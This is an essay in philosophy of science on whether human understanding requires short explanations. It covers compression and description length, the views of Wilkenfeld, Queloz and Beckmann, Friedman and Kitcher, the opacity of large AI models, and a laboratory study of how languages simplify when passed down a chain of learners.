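# Does human understanding require simple explanations, and can opaque AI models still give it?

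## What it means to understand something, and how simplicity is measured

People usually say they understand a complicated thing when they have a short account of it, such as Newton's law of gravitation for the orbits of the planets, or the main idea of a proof from which a mathematician can work out the remaining lines. Artificial intelligence (AI) models now make predictions, produce designs and prove theorems by calculations far too large for anyone to follow. This raises the questions of whether a person needs a short account in order to understand, and whether a simpler, readable model built to stand in for an opaque one gives real understanding or just the feeling of it. Answering either question requires definitions of "understand" and "simple".

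### Two ways of having a proof

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof of soundness for an exam. Such a proof shows that the rules of a logical system never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The student could write out every line, but forgetting even a trivial step would have left him lost. An experienced logician instead remembers that the proof goes by induction on the length of derivations and works out the rest from the rules of the system, probably in different words each time.

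A person can know that a formal system is sound without a proof, on a teacher's word. Understanding why it is sound takes more, but philosophers disagree about how much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports a case from Bradford Skow in which someone knows that litmus paper turned red because it was put in acid, but doesn't understand why it turned red because they have no idea how acid does that. Stephen Grimm thinks this standard is too strict. A cook whose eyes are watering seems to understand that onions are the reason, even without knowing any of the chemistry. Most of the disagreement goes away if understanding comes in degrees, with the cook near the bottom of the scale.

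Understanding a whole subject is broader than understanding one proof. Besides rebuilding this proof, the logician can tell which step would fail if someone added a faulty rule, and she could write a soundness proof for a system she has never seen. To understand a subject in this sense is to grasp how its parts depend on one another well enough to explain it and handle new cases. This is the sense that matters when scientists ask whether an AI system has taught them anything about proteins or the weather.

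Philosophers mostly use "grasping" a connection to mean being able to do something with it. Alison Hills calls this ability cognitive control. Someone may accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two ideas connect. A person who grasps the connection can draw further conclusions from it. Grimm compares the thing grasped to a map of causes with adjustable values, which lets a person predict what else will change when one value changes. Emily Sullivan doubts that such abilities distinguish understanding from ordinary knowledge, which requires abilities too. For example, a driver knows that the light is red only if she would have noticed had it been green. The feeling of insight is a poor guide to whether someone understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the psychologist Frank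 Keil found that people often wrongly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations, and the other computes it from the formula d = ½gt². On a test, the table gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and the formula for 76%, because the formula leaves out air friction. But a user of the formula can also predict a fall on the Moon by changing the value of g, while the table is useless there until somebody drops things on the Moon and records the results. Anyone who equates understanding with the test score has to prefer the table despite this limitation.

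Strictly speaking, the formula is false, since real objects fall through air. It is an idealisation, a deliberate falsehood in a model, such as a frictionless plane, that makes it easier to see what matters. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik think understanding need not rest on truths. For Potochnik, the world contains many entangled causal patterns, and scientists get some of them right by misdescribing the rest. Michael Strevens gives truth a larger role. The ideal gas law sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero, and he takes this to convey the truth that those forces make no difference to how a gas's pressure varies with its volume. On both accounts, people can learn from a model that is wrong in places. Strevens's account also explains which errors are harmless, which is useful to know about any simple model of a large AI system, since it will almost always be wrong somewhere.

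### Counting simplicity in bits

The most exact definition of simplicity comes from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it or, for a function, the shortest program that computes it. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of a string of 10,000 bits in which 0001 repeats 2,500 times. A one-line program can print it. For a record of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly contain the whole record and just print it.

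The choice of programming language matters little for long strings, because switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string. A worse practical problem is that no program can find the shortest program for every string. Someone who has searched for a short description and failed therefore cannot, in general, conclude that none exists.

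Statisticians get round this with description length, which they can calculate. They choose a model M and count the bits needed to state it, L(M). Then they add the bits needed to state the data D for a reader who already has the model, L(D|M). The total is

L(M) + L(D|M)

and the minimum description length principle is to prefer the model with the smallest total. The two terms pull against each other. A curve that passes through every point of a noisy graph leaves no errors to list, but it needs about as many coefficients as there are points, and it usually predicts new points badly. A straight line costs little to state and may miss the pattern.

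A string of 1,000 bits that alternates between 0 and 1, except in 50 places where the bit is wrong, can be described in about a third of its raw length. The model is the rule "alternate, starting with 0", which takes a few dozen bits at most in any sensible language. The exceptions need more. Picking one item from N possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so naming one place among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and naming 50 places one after another takes about 500. But the order of the exceptions does not matter, so the description only has to identify which set of 50 places it is. There are about 10⁸⁵ such sets, so identifying one takes about 282 bits. The whole string therefore takes about 282 bits, plus the short rule, plus roughly 10 bits to state that there are 50 exceptions.

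The saving depends on how well the rule fits. With 500 exceptions, listing them alone would take about 995 bits, so the rule would be useless. Grünwald proves by counting that practically every rule fits a random string this badly. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ descriptions shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a description that saves more than 20 bits.

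Grünwald defends the preference for short descriptions as a learning strategy that can work even in a complicated environment, so the preference does not imply that the world is simple. For neural networks, L(M) has no single value, because stating the parameters in bits requires rounding them, and the result depends on the precision chosen. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this choice also changes the trade-off between the two terms.

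### Short in bits, hard for a person

A short program can print a million digits of π, so the digits have a short description, even though someone who did not know their source would see noise. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of a program, not how long it takes to run or how hard its steps are to follow. Shortening a description also does not always help understanding. Spotting a run of similar symbols in a proof would shorten the computer file that stores it, but Wilkenfeld grants that this would not help anyone understand the proof.

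Logic supplies a harder case. Textbooks use several connectives, among them "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that the stroke ↑, which means "not both", is enough on its own. In 1917 Jean Nicod derived the logic of these connectives from a single axiom. The stroke was the only connective in the system that Wilkenfeld's fellow student had to deal with. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) take this example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. They observe that the economical system is much more opaque to people than the usual one. "A or B" turns into (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements become even more unwieldy. Their explanation is that cutting the vocabulary lowers one term of the description length, L(M), but raises the other, L(D|M), because every ordinary piece of reasoning takes more symbols to write.

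That is right for someone who writes everything in strokes, but length in bits still doesn't match ease of understanding. Anyone may add a few lines that define "and", "or" and "not" in terms of the stroke, and the long statements then shrink back to their normal size. The two systems now differ by only a small constant in bits, but the difference is still large for a reader who has to follow a derivation from Nicod's axiom. What a person finds short also depends on what she has already learned. For example, "by induction on the length of derivations" is a brief instruction only to somebody who knows how to do induction.

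### Opacity

Humphreys (2009) gave the standard definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A proof that a student has not yet read is opaque to her only in the weaker sense, since she may be able to work through it in an afternoon. A large simulation is opaque to her in the stronger sense, because no amount of work would let her check every arithmetical step.

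A system with a short description can still be hard to understand. Some of Humphreys's examples are simulations in which many individual agents follow set rules, and large-scale patterns appear that nobody could have obtained without running the program. The rules may fit on a page, but people cannot follow how they produce the pattern.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that the definition does not make clear which elements are relevant. Suppose a climate simulation calculates a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres. If the relevant elements are the model's states at successive times, scientists can find them in the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are individual additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why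 its outcomes arise.

Here, an opaque model is one whose workings are too large or tangled for a person to follow, even if they can see every number in it. This definition suits neural networks better than one based on a count of unknown steps. Anyone who has a network's file can read all its numbers and redo any single multiplication by hand without getting closer to the reason for its answer. Most accounts attribute opacity to some limit of the person. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some of it has another source. If so, a cleverer observer would not eliminate all of it.

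### Three claims inside one question

The belief that understanding requires simplicity often combines three claims about different things:

- About minds: people can hold only short accounts in their heads.
- About understanding: to understand something consists in having a short account of it.
- About the world: every system has an account that is both short and accurate.

The claim about minds is psychological, and it could be true even if the claim about understanding is false. Queloz and Beckmann hold roughly this combination. They accept that people cannot use a model too complex to remember, but they take understanding to be a mental model of how the parts of a domain relate, and treat compression as something that this model makes possible. The opposite combination is also possible. If the student with the memorised proof had a perfect memory, a million lines would be as easy for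 him as ten, but he still would not understand the proof. If that is because he lacks a short account, then the claim about understanding is true even though the claim about minds is false, at least for him.

Taken literally, the claim about the world is false, as the random string shows. It is more worth debating for systems that people want to understand, such as cells, economies and trained neural networks. These may resemble the alternating string with its 50 exceptions, or they may have so many exceptions that listing them takes up most of the description. Suppose that some of these systems have no short account. If understanding a system means having a short account of it, nobody can understand them, not even a being with unlimited memory. If only the claim about minds is true, an unaided person could not understand them, but perhaps a team could, or one person with notes and a computer.

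The word "short" also means different things in these claims. In the claim about understanding, it means shorter than a full listing of the data, and in the claim about minds, it means short enough for a person to grasp. A model that takes a billion bits to state but shortens the description of the data by ten billion is short by the first standard and far too long by the second. Much of what large AI models have learned may be short only in the first sense.

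There are five main views on how simplicity and understanding are related. Wilkenfeld holds that understanding is compression, so a person understands better when they can generate more useful information from a smaller accurate representation. Queloz and Beckmann hold that human understanding is simple because people need to remember what they understand, show others that they can be trusted, and teach it. A third view, opposed to both, is that a person can understand a system through a long and intricate account. A fourth is that some systems have no short explanation. The fifth is that a simple model of an opaque model can give real understanding, even though it leaves out or distorts much of what goes on inside the original.

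## The view that understanding is compression

### Why a law has to be short

A precursor of Wilkenfeld's view appears in Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686). Leibniz imagines someone drawing points on a page at random. However the points fall, some formula gives a line that passes through all of them in the order they were drawn. Another formula could trace the outline of anyone's face. Events therefore always follow some rule, so it means little that they do. But Leibniz adds that "when a rule is very complex, what fits it is seen as irregular".

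Leibniz believed that God chose the world with the simplest laws and the greatest variety of events. He did not claim that a very complicated rule is no law at all. The mathematician Hermann Weyl went further in 1932, arguing that the idea of a law is empty if laws can be arbitrarily complicated.

Gregory Chaitin's *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005) restates Weyl's point in terms of program length, measured in bits. Chaitin, who helped found the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, treats a theory as a computer program whose output is the facts. A program can always simply contain the facts and print them, but such a program is as long as the facts and explains nothing. A theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than what it produces, which Chaitin sums up as "comprehension is compression". In his view, people understood things before computers but could not measure how well.

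The best support for the slogan is the link between compression and prediction. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that if a forecaster gives an outcome probability p, the ideal code for her forecasts uses log₂(1/p) bits to record it. A wet day takes about 0.15 bits if she gave rain a 90% chance, and one bit if she gave it 50%. Over a year, a better forecaster can record the weather in fewer bits. Anything that helps a person predict what happens also shortens her description of it. Understanding a subject is supposed to help with new cases, so it ought to show up as compression.

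Some AI researchers equate understanding with compression. Queloz and Beckmann cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that a network which predicts the next word well enough must have learned something about the world that the words describe. His example is predicting the end of a detective story, which takes some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the case.

### Fewer brute facts

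Philosophers of science reached a similar idea by a different argument. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) asked why describing molecules breaking apart from each other helps people understand why heated water turns to steam. He argued that the description must do more than lead them to expect steam, because a falling barometer leads people to expect a storm without helping them understand why it comes. He also rejected the view that explanations relate strange things to familiar ones, because people are familiar with refrigerators but few understand how they work.

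Friedman illustrates his own answer with the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a crowd of moving molecules. If molecules obey the laws of mechanics, three otherwise separate facts about gases follow, at least approximately: how pressure, volume and temperature are related, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat it takes to warm them. The same laws also yield Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's for falling bodies. If the theory had accounted for only one of these facts, Friedman argues, it would have replaced one brute fact with another without adding to anyone's understanding. In his view, understanding grows when people have fewer independent facts to accept without explanation, even if the remaining facts are as strange as those of quantum mechanics.

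The trouble is how to count facts. Joining four laws with "and" turns them into one sentence but explains nothing. Friedman proposed counting a statement as several if people could have separate grounds for accepting its parts. The four laws rest on different evidence, so the joined sentence still counts as four. He admitted he had little to say about what makes grounds separate.

Philip Kitcher developed the idea further by counting patterns of argument instead of laws. On his account, a theory unifies a subject if scientists can derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns. One of his examples is a city where about 104 boys are born for every 100 girls, year after year. A complete causal history of the births would be enormous and irrelevant. The explanation is that natural selection favours equal numbers at the age of reproduction, and more boys than girls die before reaching it.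 The same pattern of argument works for other populations. But "P, therefore P" is also a single pattern, and scientists could derive every accepted truth with it, so Kitcher needed extra rules to exclude it.

Compression has an advantage over the older accounts because counting bits avoids both difficulties. Joining four laws with "and" does not make them shorter, and someone who derives each fact from itself still has to list every fact.

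### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld shares the unifiers' main idea but applies it to whatever a person has in her head, not only to arguments. He says one person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she has a representation and a process that together generate more useful information about the object from an accurate, shorter description. The object can be anything, including a proof, a painting or an event.

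The definition is comparative. Whether someone understands a subject outright depends on how much understanding the context requires. Wilkenfeld thinks he understands first-order logic in most contexts, but perhaps not if he were competing for a job with Alfred Tarski, one of the great logicians of the twentieth century.

The context also determines which kind of information is useful. Knowing which fonts her logic textbook uses won't help a student in a logic exam. She also needs some sense of what is relevant. Otherwise, someone who produced truths indiscriminately could count as understanding more than someone who chose relevant ones.

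The representation is what a person stores, and the process is her ability to work out the rest. Wilkenfeld suspects that students who have just crammed for an exam could recite more facts about logic than he could, perhaps including a 20- or 30-step derivation he has never memorised. He understands more because he can produce that derivation from much less stored information.

The accuracy requirement prevents a short falsehood from counting as understanding. As Morales Carbonell notes in *Compressing Graphs*, falsehoods can make a representation more compressible, just as new truths can. The requirement matters little, though. Description length already penalises a false rule, because each of its errors is listed as an exception, and Wilkenfeld is willing to drop the requirement for anyone who thinks that people can gain understanding from falsehoods.

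The final clause, about the shorter description, uses the sum L(M) + L(D|M). For a soundness proof, the model M is the plan of the proof, which is to show that every line of a derivation is true whenever the assumptions behind it are true. The proof assumes this holds for all the lines so far and considers the next one. That line is either a new assumption, which needs no proof, or comes from earlier lines by one of the rules. So it is enough to check each rule against the meanings of the logical words. In a system with the usual connectives, for example, the rule that leads from "A and B" to "A" passes because "A and B" is true only when both parts are. The other rules need similar checks, some of them longer.

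An experienced logician has to remember only this plan, the rules of the system and what the symbols mean, while Wilkenfeld's fellow student had to remember his whole proof. She would be stuck too if she forgot the rules or how induction works, but she can work out far more from each thing she remembers.

Some people object that science often makes things more complicated. For example, physicists now explain heat by the statistics of huge numbers of molecules. Wilkenfeld replies that the smallest mental state sufficient for understanding heat either fits in a physicist's head, in which case it is a simplification, or is too big to fit, in which case it can't be what people mean when they say that she understands heat. He is right that whatever a person holds in her head is smaller than the world it represents, but that follows from the limits of memory. It does not show that being small is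 what makes it understanding, since a person can also hold the word "heat" in her head without understanding heat.

### From Brahe's tables to Newton's law

The history of astronomy supports the view better. Late in the sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets more precisely than anyone before him. Johannes Kepler used these records to work out three laws: planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it, according to a fixed formula. Isaac Newton later derived these laws from his laws of motion and gravitation. Queloz and Beckmann use this sequence to show understanding and compression growing together.

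A rough calculation shows how much Kepler's laws can shorten a record of observations. Suppose an astronomer has a table of one planet's position along the zodiac every night for twenty years, to the nearest sixtieth of a degree. A circle has 21,600 such positions, so each entry takes about 14.4 bits, and the 7,300 entries take about 105,000. With Kepler's laws, she can calculate the positions from six numbers for the planet's orbit and six for the Earth's, then store only the corrections needed to recover the table. If her calculations are never off by more than two sixtieths of a degree, each correction has one of five values and takes about 2.3 bits. The corrections take about 17,000 bits in total, and the laws and the twelve numbers add only a little. Most of what the corrections record is measurement error. She can also use the laws to calculate positions beyond the end of the table.

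For this one table, Newton's law saves almost nothing beyond what Kepler's laws of planetary motion already save. It saves more when the data also include comets, tides and falling stones, which Kepler's laws do not cover, because one short set of laws then replaces many. That set also explains Kepler's three laws, which had been brute facts until then.

### Shorthand and zip files

Queloz and Beckmann also imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The new book is much shorter, but the stenographer has learned no astronomy. Taken literally, Wilkenfeld's definition wrongly implies that if she memorised the shorthand, she would understand the planets better than someone who had memorised the original, because she could produce all of Brahe's information about them from a shorter description.

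Wilkenfeld replies to a similar case, in which someone spots a run of similar symbols in a proof. His definition is about what enables people to reconstruct information, and he thinks people hardly ever store proofs by such tricks. But people do use shorthand, so this reply doesn't work for the stenographer. Queloz and Beckmann have a better answer. The stenographer shortens the book using patterns in how Brahe wrote, whereas Kepler shortened it using patterns in how planets move, so only Kepler's laws help people predict where Venus will be tomorrow night.

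The number of bits a rule saves is a poor measure of how deep an understanding it gives, even when the rule, unlike the stenographer's, is about planets. Any patient stargazer could find the rule that a planet moves about as far tonight as it did last night. With the same measurement errors as before, its corrections take about 4 bits a night, or 29,000 bits for the whole table, so it removes more than two thirds of the original 105,000 bits. Kepler's laws remove only another 12,000, yet they provide nearly everything that anyone would call understanding the planets.

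A defender of this view can reply that a table of nightly positions is the wrong test, because Kepler's laws still work well for predicting where Mars will be next year, while the stargazer's rule is useless for that. That is right, but it means the choice of task distinguishes the two rules much more sharply than the saving in bits does.

Zip files raise the same problem without involving a person. A zip program replaces a repeated string with a pointer to the earlier copy and gives common symbols shorter codes. It can shrink a novel considerably, but nobody thinks it understands the plot. Wilkenfeld can answer that his definition is about people. Queloz and Beckmann instead reply that the program is slightly sensitive to the text, because it captures regularities in strings of symbols, but not to what the text is about. They report that Grégoire Delétang and colleagues turned a standard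 file compressor into a crude predictor and used it to generate new data, which was noisy.

This explains the case well, but it creates a problem for Chaitin's slogan. If any compression is comprehension, then a zip program comprehends a little, and most people would rather give up the slogan than accept that.

### One connective in place of five

In 1993 Humphreys objected to the unifiers with the example of the Sheffer stroke, the logical connective that means "not both". A logic with one connective and one axiom requires us to accept less than the usual systems do, but it is much worse for understanding. *Functional completeness*, a logic textbook chapter from the Open Logic Project, gives the usual reason for leaving such connectives out of the standard language: they are cumbersome to use.

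Description length can explain part of this. A truth table for a connective that joins two statements has four rows, so it takes four bits, and the table for "not" takes two. Defining "and", "or", "if … then", "if and only if" and "not" therefore takes 18 bits, while defining the stroke takes four. The stroke saves 14 bits in L(M), once. But "A if and only if B" becomes

((A↑(B↑B))↑(B↑(A↑A)))↑((A↑(B↑B))↑(B↑(A↑A)))

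This has 12 letters and 11 strokes, while the usual version has two letters and one connective. Even at one bit each, the 20 extra symbols add more bits than using the stroke saved, and L(D|M) grows again with every such statement.

This does not explain why derivations from the single axiom stay hard to follow even when abbreviations bring back the usual connectives. Wilkenfeld's answer is that most of us can only learn the stroke system by brute memorisation, so it does not compress anything in our heads. In reply to a suggestion that the stroke is merely unfamiliar, he points out that Gottlob Frege's logic used only "not" and "if … then", which everyone knows. Yet the later systems of natural deduction, designed to follow the way people reason, still seem to improve understanding.

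Chaitin cannot give this answer, because in *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002) he deliberately ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. He thinks the amount of information in a theory matters more than the time needed to get results from it, but a person following a proof cares about both.

The stroke is also a good compression for some purposes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sheffer Stroke*, engineers call the electronic version a universal gate because all the other gates can be built from it. Queloz and Beckmann add that anyone who learns that one connective is enough has learned something important about logic. The same short system can help a person understand how logic is built and also make logic harder for her to use.

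### A single cause

The philosopher Edouard Machery objected to Wilkenfeld that people can seem to understand something without compression. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter, for example, knows that he came home late because a meeting ran long, but she has only one fact about one cause, with nothing to unpack. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition only ranks people by how well they understand something. His wife has sat through meetings herself, so she can say what makes them run over and how he probably felt. She understands his lateness better than his daughter does because she can get more out of the same fact. He allows that the child may have some understanding too.

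The ranking is surely right, but it doesn't explain what the child's own understanding consists in. If that understanding is not compression, then compression at most adds to understanding. Wilkenfeld could concede less to the objection. A child who understands why her father was late can probably say that he would have been on time if the meeting had ended early. She infers this further fact by combining what she heard with what she knows about people who have to stay somewhere. If she could not infer even that, it would be natural to say that she knows the reason but does not understand it.

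### Whether usefulness does the work

A commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that usefulness alone explained his examples and that he could replace "compression" with "useful knowledge". Wilkenfeld answers that understanding lets people generate new information, and that it would be odd to treat someone who can draw one new consequence from a theory as equal to someone who can produce whole new proofs. He concludes that the ratio of what a person can generate to what they started with must matter, and he identifies this ratio with compression.

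This works for the student with the memorised proof. He and the logician can write out the same thing in the exam, so what they know is equally useful there, and they differ in how much each had to store. In other cases, understanding depends more on usefulness than Wilkenfeld admits. The rule that storms follow a falling barometer shortens the record of storms for anyone who has the readings, but as Friedman saw, it does not help them understand why storms come. Wilkenfeld's definition does not mention causes, because he wants it to cover mathematics as well. He holds that when people ask why something happened and mean what caused it, only causal information is useful. This excludes the barometer rule, but through the requirement that information be useful rather than through compression, since the rule is already as short as anyone could want.

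Wilkenfeld comes close to conceding the point in a footnote about 22 data points that lie near a quadratic curve. The quadratic takes three numbers to state, but anyone who wants the exact data must also store the error at each point. A degree-ten polynomial follows the points closely and takes less to store than the quadratic plus all the errors. He accepts that the degree-ten polynomial gives more understanding of these 22 points alone. The quadratic gives more understanding only of the wider world that the points came from, because it predicts new points better.

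A narrower claim than Chaitin's slogan is defensible. A compression adds to a person's understanding of a subject if it draws on how the subject works and she can apply it to cases beyond the data. The number of bits saved doesn't show whether either condition is met. We can still use it to rank people who meet both, since the one who needs less to start from probably understands more.

The condition that she can use it herself matters most when a computer does the calculating. Wilkenfeld thinks that someone who only knows which button starts a program understands very little, however good its predictions are. A scientist whose computer has frozen understands more, because she still knows what sort of result to expect and how to set up the calculation. She can also learn from results she could not have reached alone. His example is the astronomer Saul Perlmutter, who understands a certain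 type of exploding star largely because he remembers what earlier calculations showed, although he could never have done every step unaided. On this account, people can gain understanding from a calculation that nobody could follow in full, as long as they remember the result and can use it to work out something else.

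## The view that simplicity serves memory, trust and teaching

Queloz and Beckmann agree with Wilkenfeld that people who understand a subject can usually describe it briefly, but they hold that understanding is the mental model that makes the brief description possible. In their draft of September 2026, they attribute much of the simplicity of human understanding to what other people want, which is some sign that a person understands before they trust her and a way to learn what she knows in a reasonable time.

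### Why people care who understands

Airline passengers need a pilot who can cope with conditions she has never met. Queloz and Beckmann call this ability robust competence, and it is hard to observe. A pilot's record mostly covers ordinary flights, so two pilots with the same record may handle an emergency differently. Exam results have the same weakness, since a student can get full marks by rote.

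People therefore look for something quicker to check. They ask someone to explain a principle, answer a "what if" question, or work through an unusually hard case. Queloz and Beckmann propose that the concept of understanding developed as a stand-in for robust competence, to help people decide whom to trust and learn from.

These questions test for a mental model, an idea drawn from Kenneth Craik's 1943 work. The parts of such a model relate to one another much as the parts of the real thing do. A new driver may know only that she should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid that keeps the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can stop the fluid circulating, so he can work out which repair will help. Some competence has other sources, as when Achilles wins his fights mainly through strength and reflexes, with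 only a little help from any mental model of combat.

A good mental model makes events predictable, so they can be described more briefly. Suppose an observer reports every hour whether it is raining, which takes 24 bits a day. She then learns that rain in her area comes with cold fronts and lasts six hours. If at most one front passes each day and its rain starts and ends within the day, there are only 20 possible days, one dry and 19 with rain starting at different hours. Her daily report now takes about 4.3 bits. The saving is a by-product of what she has learned about the weather, which is why Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding.

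### Four pressures

On this account, four pressures shape the mental models people form. The most basic is predictivity, because nobody can act well without some idea of what will happen next. Predictivity alone would favour more and more complicated models, as long as each complication improved the predictions.

A person has to remember her model and be able to work with it in her head, which limits how complex it can be. Queloz and Beckmann treat these two requirements, storability and manipulability, as one pressure. But the model doesn't have to be as tidy as Kepler's three laws. Someone could spend ten years learning a large, messy model and use it well.

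The two social pressures, demonstrability and transmissibility, require more. Demonstrability means that a person can show her understanding quickly, as a doctor does when she explains a diagnosis to a patient. Transmissibility means that she can pass it on, which is harder because a teacher has to convey the whole model to someone else, while the doctor has to show only enough to earn trust. Queloz and Beckmann think both pressures push people towards a few general principles they can state.

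The argument from trust is weaker than the argument from teaching. A doctor can give her patient a neat explanation while using much messier reasoning to make her diagnoses, so the need to impress him may simplify only what she says. Queloz and Beckmann answer that communities turn the concept of understanding into an ideal, which people then try to live up to. That is plausible, but teaching has a more direct effect, because students start from whatever their teacher managed to get across and never receive the messy model in her head.

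### How much simplicity is worth

Queloz and Beckmann express the trade-off by adding a weight, λ, to the formula for description length. A person forming a mental model M tries to make this sum as small as possible:

L(D|M) + λL(M)

Ideally, D would be future data, since the aim is to predict, but people have only past data and so risk mistaking accidents for patterns. The weight λ sets how much simplicity matters compared with accuracy. At λ = 1, the formula is the ordinary minimum description length principle. A physicist looking for a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, while an ethnographer studying the peculiarities of one culture may have reason to set it low. Queloz and Beckmann also suggest reading λ as how strongly a person expects a simple account to exist.

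Suppose one model takes 200 bits to state and leaves 1,000 bits of errors, while another takes 900 bits and leaves 400. At λ = 1, the simple model has the lower total, 1,200 bits against 1,300. At λ = 0.5, the complicated one does, 850 against 1,100. With ten times as much data of the same kind, the errors grow to 10,000 and 4,000 bits, but the models stay the same size. The complicated model then has the lower total at λ = 1, 4,900 bits against 10,200, and a person would need a λ above 8.6 to prefer the simple one.

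This helps Queloz and Beckmann's case. Statisticians penalise complicated models to avoid mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones, but that reason weakens as data accumulate. Anyone who still wants a short theory after collecting a lot of data must have another reason, and the limits of memory and the needs of other people are good candidates. But the formula cannot show which of them matters more, because it combines them all in one number.

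### Opaque understanding

Queloz and Beckmann use the two terms of the formula to map four kinds of understanding, which shade into one another.

| | Weak predictions | Strong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple model** | Schematic: a historian's grasp of a period | Elegant: Newton's laws |
| **Complicated model** | Nascent: Brahe's catalogue | Opaque: large neural networks and climate models |

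Simple patterns of political pressure and human motive help historians judge what might have happened if nobody had assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, even though historians have no laws that predict wars. Opaque understanding, by contrast, provides excellent predictions, but the model behind them is too complicated to remember, explain or teach.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that we should expect opaque understanding from a system trained only to predict, because it has nobody to persuade or teach. On this view, people need simplicity because of how they live, and a being with a vast memory and no companions could understand the planets through a model that would fill a library.

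The conclusion is best taken as a tendency. Training for prediction does not reward a model for being readable, but it can still produce a readable model if the subject has a simple pattern. Opacity can also have other causes. Scientists who build climate models have to defend them to colleagues and teach them to students, yet the models are still opaque, presumably because the climate is complicated.

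There is also a tension in Queloz and Beckmann's theory, because it makes simplicity part of good understanding even for a being that has no use for it. They say that understanding is deeper when the mental model is more accurate, covers more and is more compressed, so a neural network that predicts as well and as widely as a physicist, but with a far bigger model, understands less deeply than she does. They could avoid this by grading depth on accuracy and coverage alone, and treating compression as a virtue that matters to people.

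### Good explainers

Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, also starts from the purpose of the concept of understanding. He follows the philosopher Edward Craig, who argued that people speak of "knowing" to recommend good sources of information. Hannon proposes that people say someone "understands" why something is so to pick out a good explainer. People want explanations to help them predict and control things, and out of curiosity, as when they wonder what killed the dinosaurs. Nobody can work everything out alone, so it is useful to know who explains things well.

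Hannon considers Barney, who can neither speak nor write but saw how some milk got onto the floor. Barney seems to understand why the milk is there, even though he can't explain it to anyone else. Hannon replies that Barney can explain it to himself, which is enough for understanding. Hannon says the same of Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island. But he thinks infants don't understand things, because they can't form explanations, and that we say they do as a courtesy.

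The reply preserves the definition but weakens its link to the social purpose. If Barney is explaining the milk only to himself, his explanation can be as long and untidy as he likes. Simplicity matters only when he explains it to somebody else, and then it depends on the listener. Hannon notes that someone may count as a good explainer in a primary school classroom but not at a meeting of experts.

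Queloz and Beckmann reverse the order of Hannon's account. They think people are looking for robust competence, and that a good explanation is one sign of it. The two accounts differ on a network that predicts well but cannot produce any explanation, even for its own use. By Hannon's standard, which he meant for humans, it would not understand why anything happens. Queloz and Beckmann can say it has opaque understanding if its predictions draw on how the subject works.

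### Understanding that nobody can put into words

A long philosophical tradition holds that the deepest understanding cannot be reduced to principles. Aristotle's person of practical wisdom sees what to do in a particular case without applying a rule. Master craftsmen, experienced judges and chicken sexers (who sort newly hatched chicks by sex) may be unable to say how they do their work. If these people understand something, it seems wrong to tie understanding to short, teachable accounts.

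Queloz and Beckmann reply that a mental model can be tacit. A chess grandmaster's sense of a good position is a model of the game even if she cannot describe it. They add that a wise person has learned which features of a predicament matter, rather than storing every predicament he has met, so he can anticipate what a new situation calls for. His ability to handle new cases is evidence that he has compressed what he learned. Finally, they claim only that people are under pressure to make their understanding simple, and this pressure is more effective in physics than in ethics.

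This answers the charge that their definition leaves out tacit understanding. But tacit understanding is compressed only in the weak sense that it is shorter than a full list of past cases, and it may still be far too long to write down. People can also pass on understanding without stating it, as when a craft apprentice spends years copying a master and being corrected. So teaching requires short principles mainly when time is limited, as in a lecture course.

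### Passing a language down a chain

Laboratory experiments can test on a small scale whether passing something on makes it simpler. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked 80 students to learn an "alien" language with written labels for 27 pictures. Each picture showed one of three shapes, in one of three colours, making one of three movements. At first the labels were random strings of syllables. Each student studied the labels for about half of the pictures and then had to label all 27. The next student in a chain of ten learned the language from those answers. The students did not know that they were learning from one another, and many did not notice that the test included new pictures.

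In four of the chains, the language shrank from 27 labels to between two and five. In one, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had different labels for different shapes. The difference between each student's labels and the previous student's, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.75 over the ten generations. Towards the end of some chains, students reproduced the whole language perfectly after seeing only half of it, because it had lost most of its distinctions.

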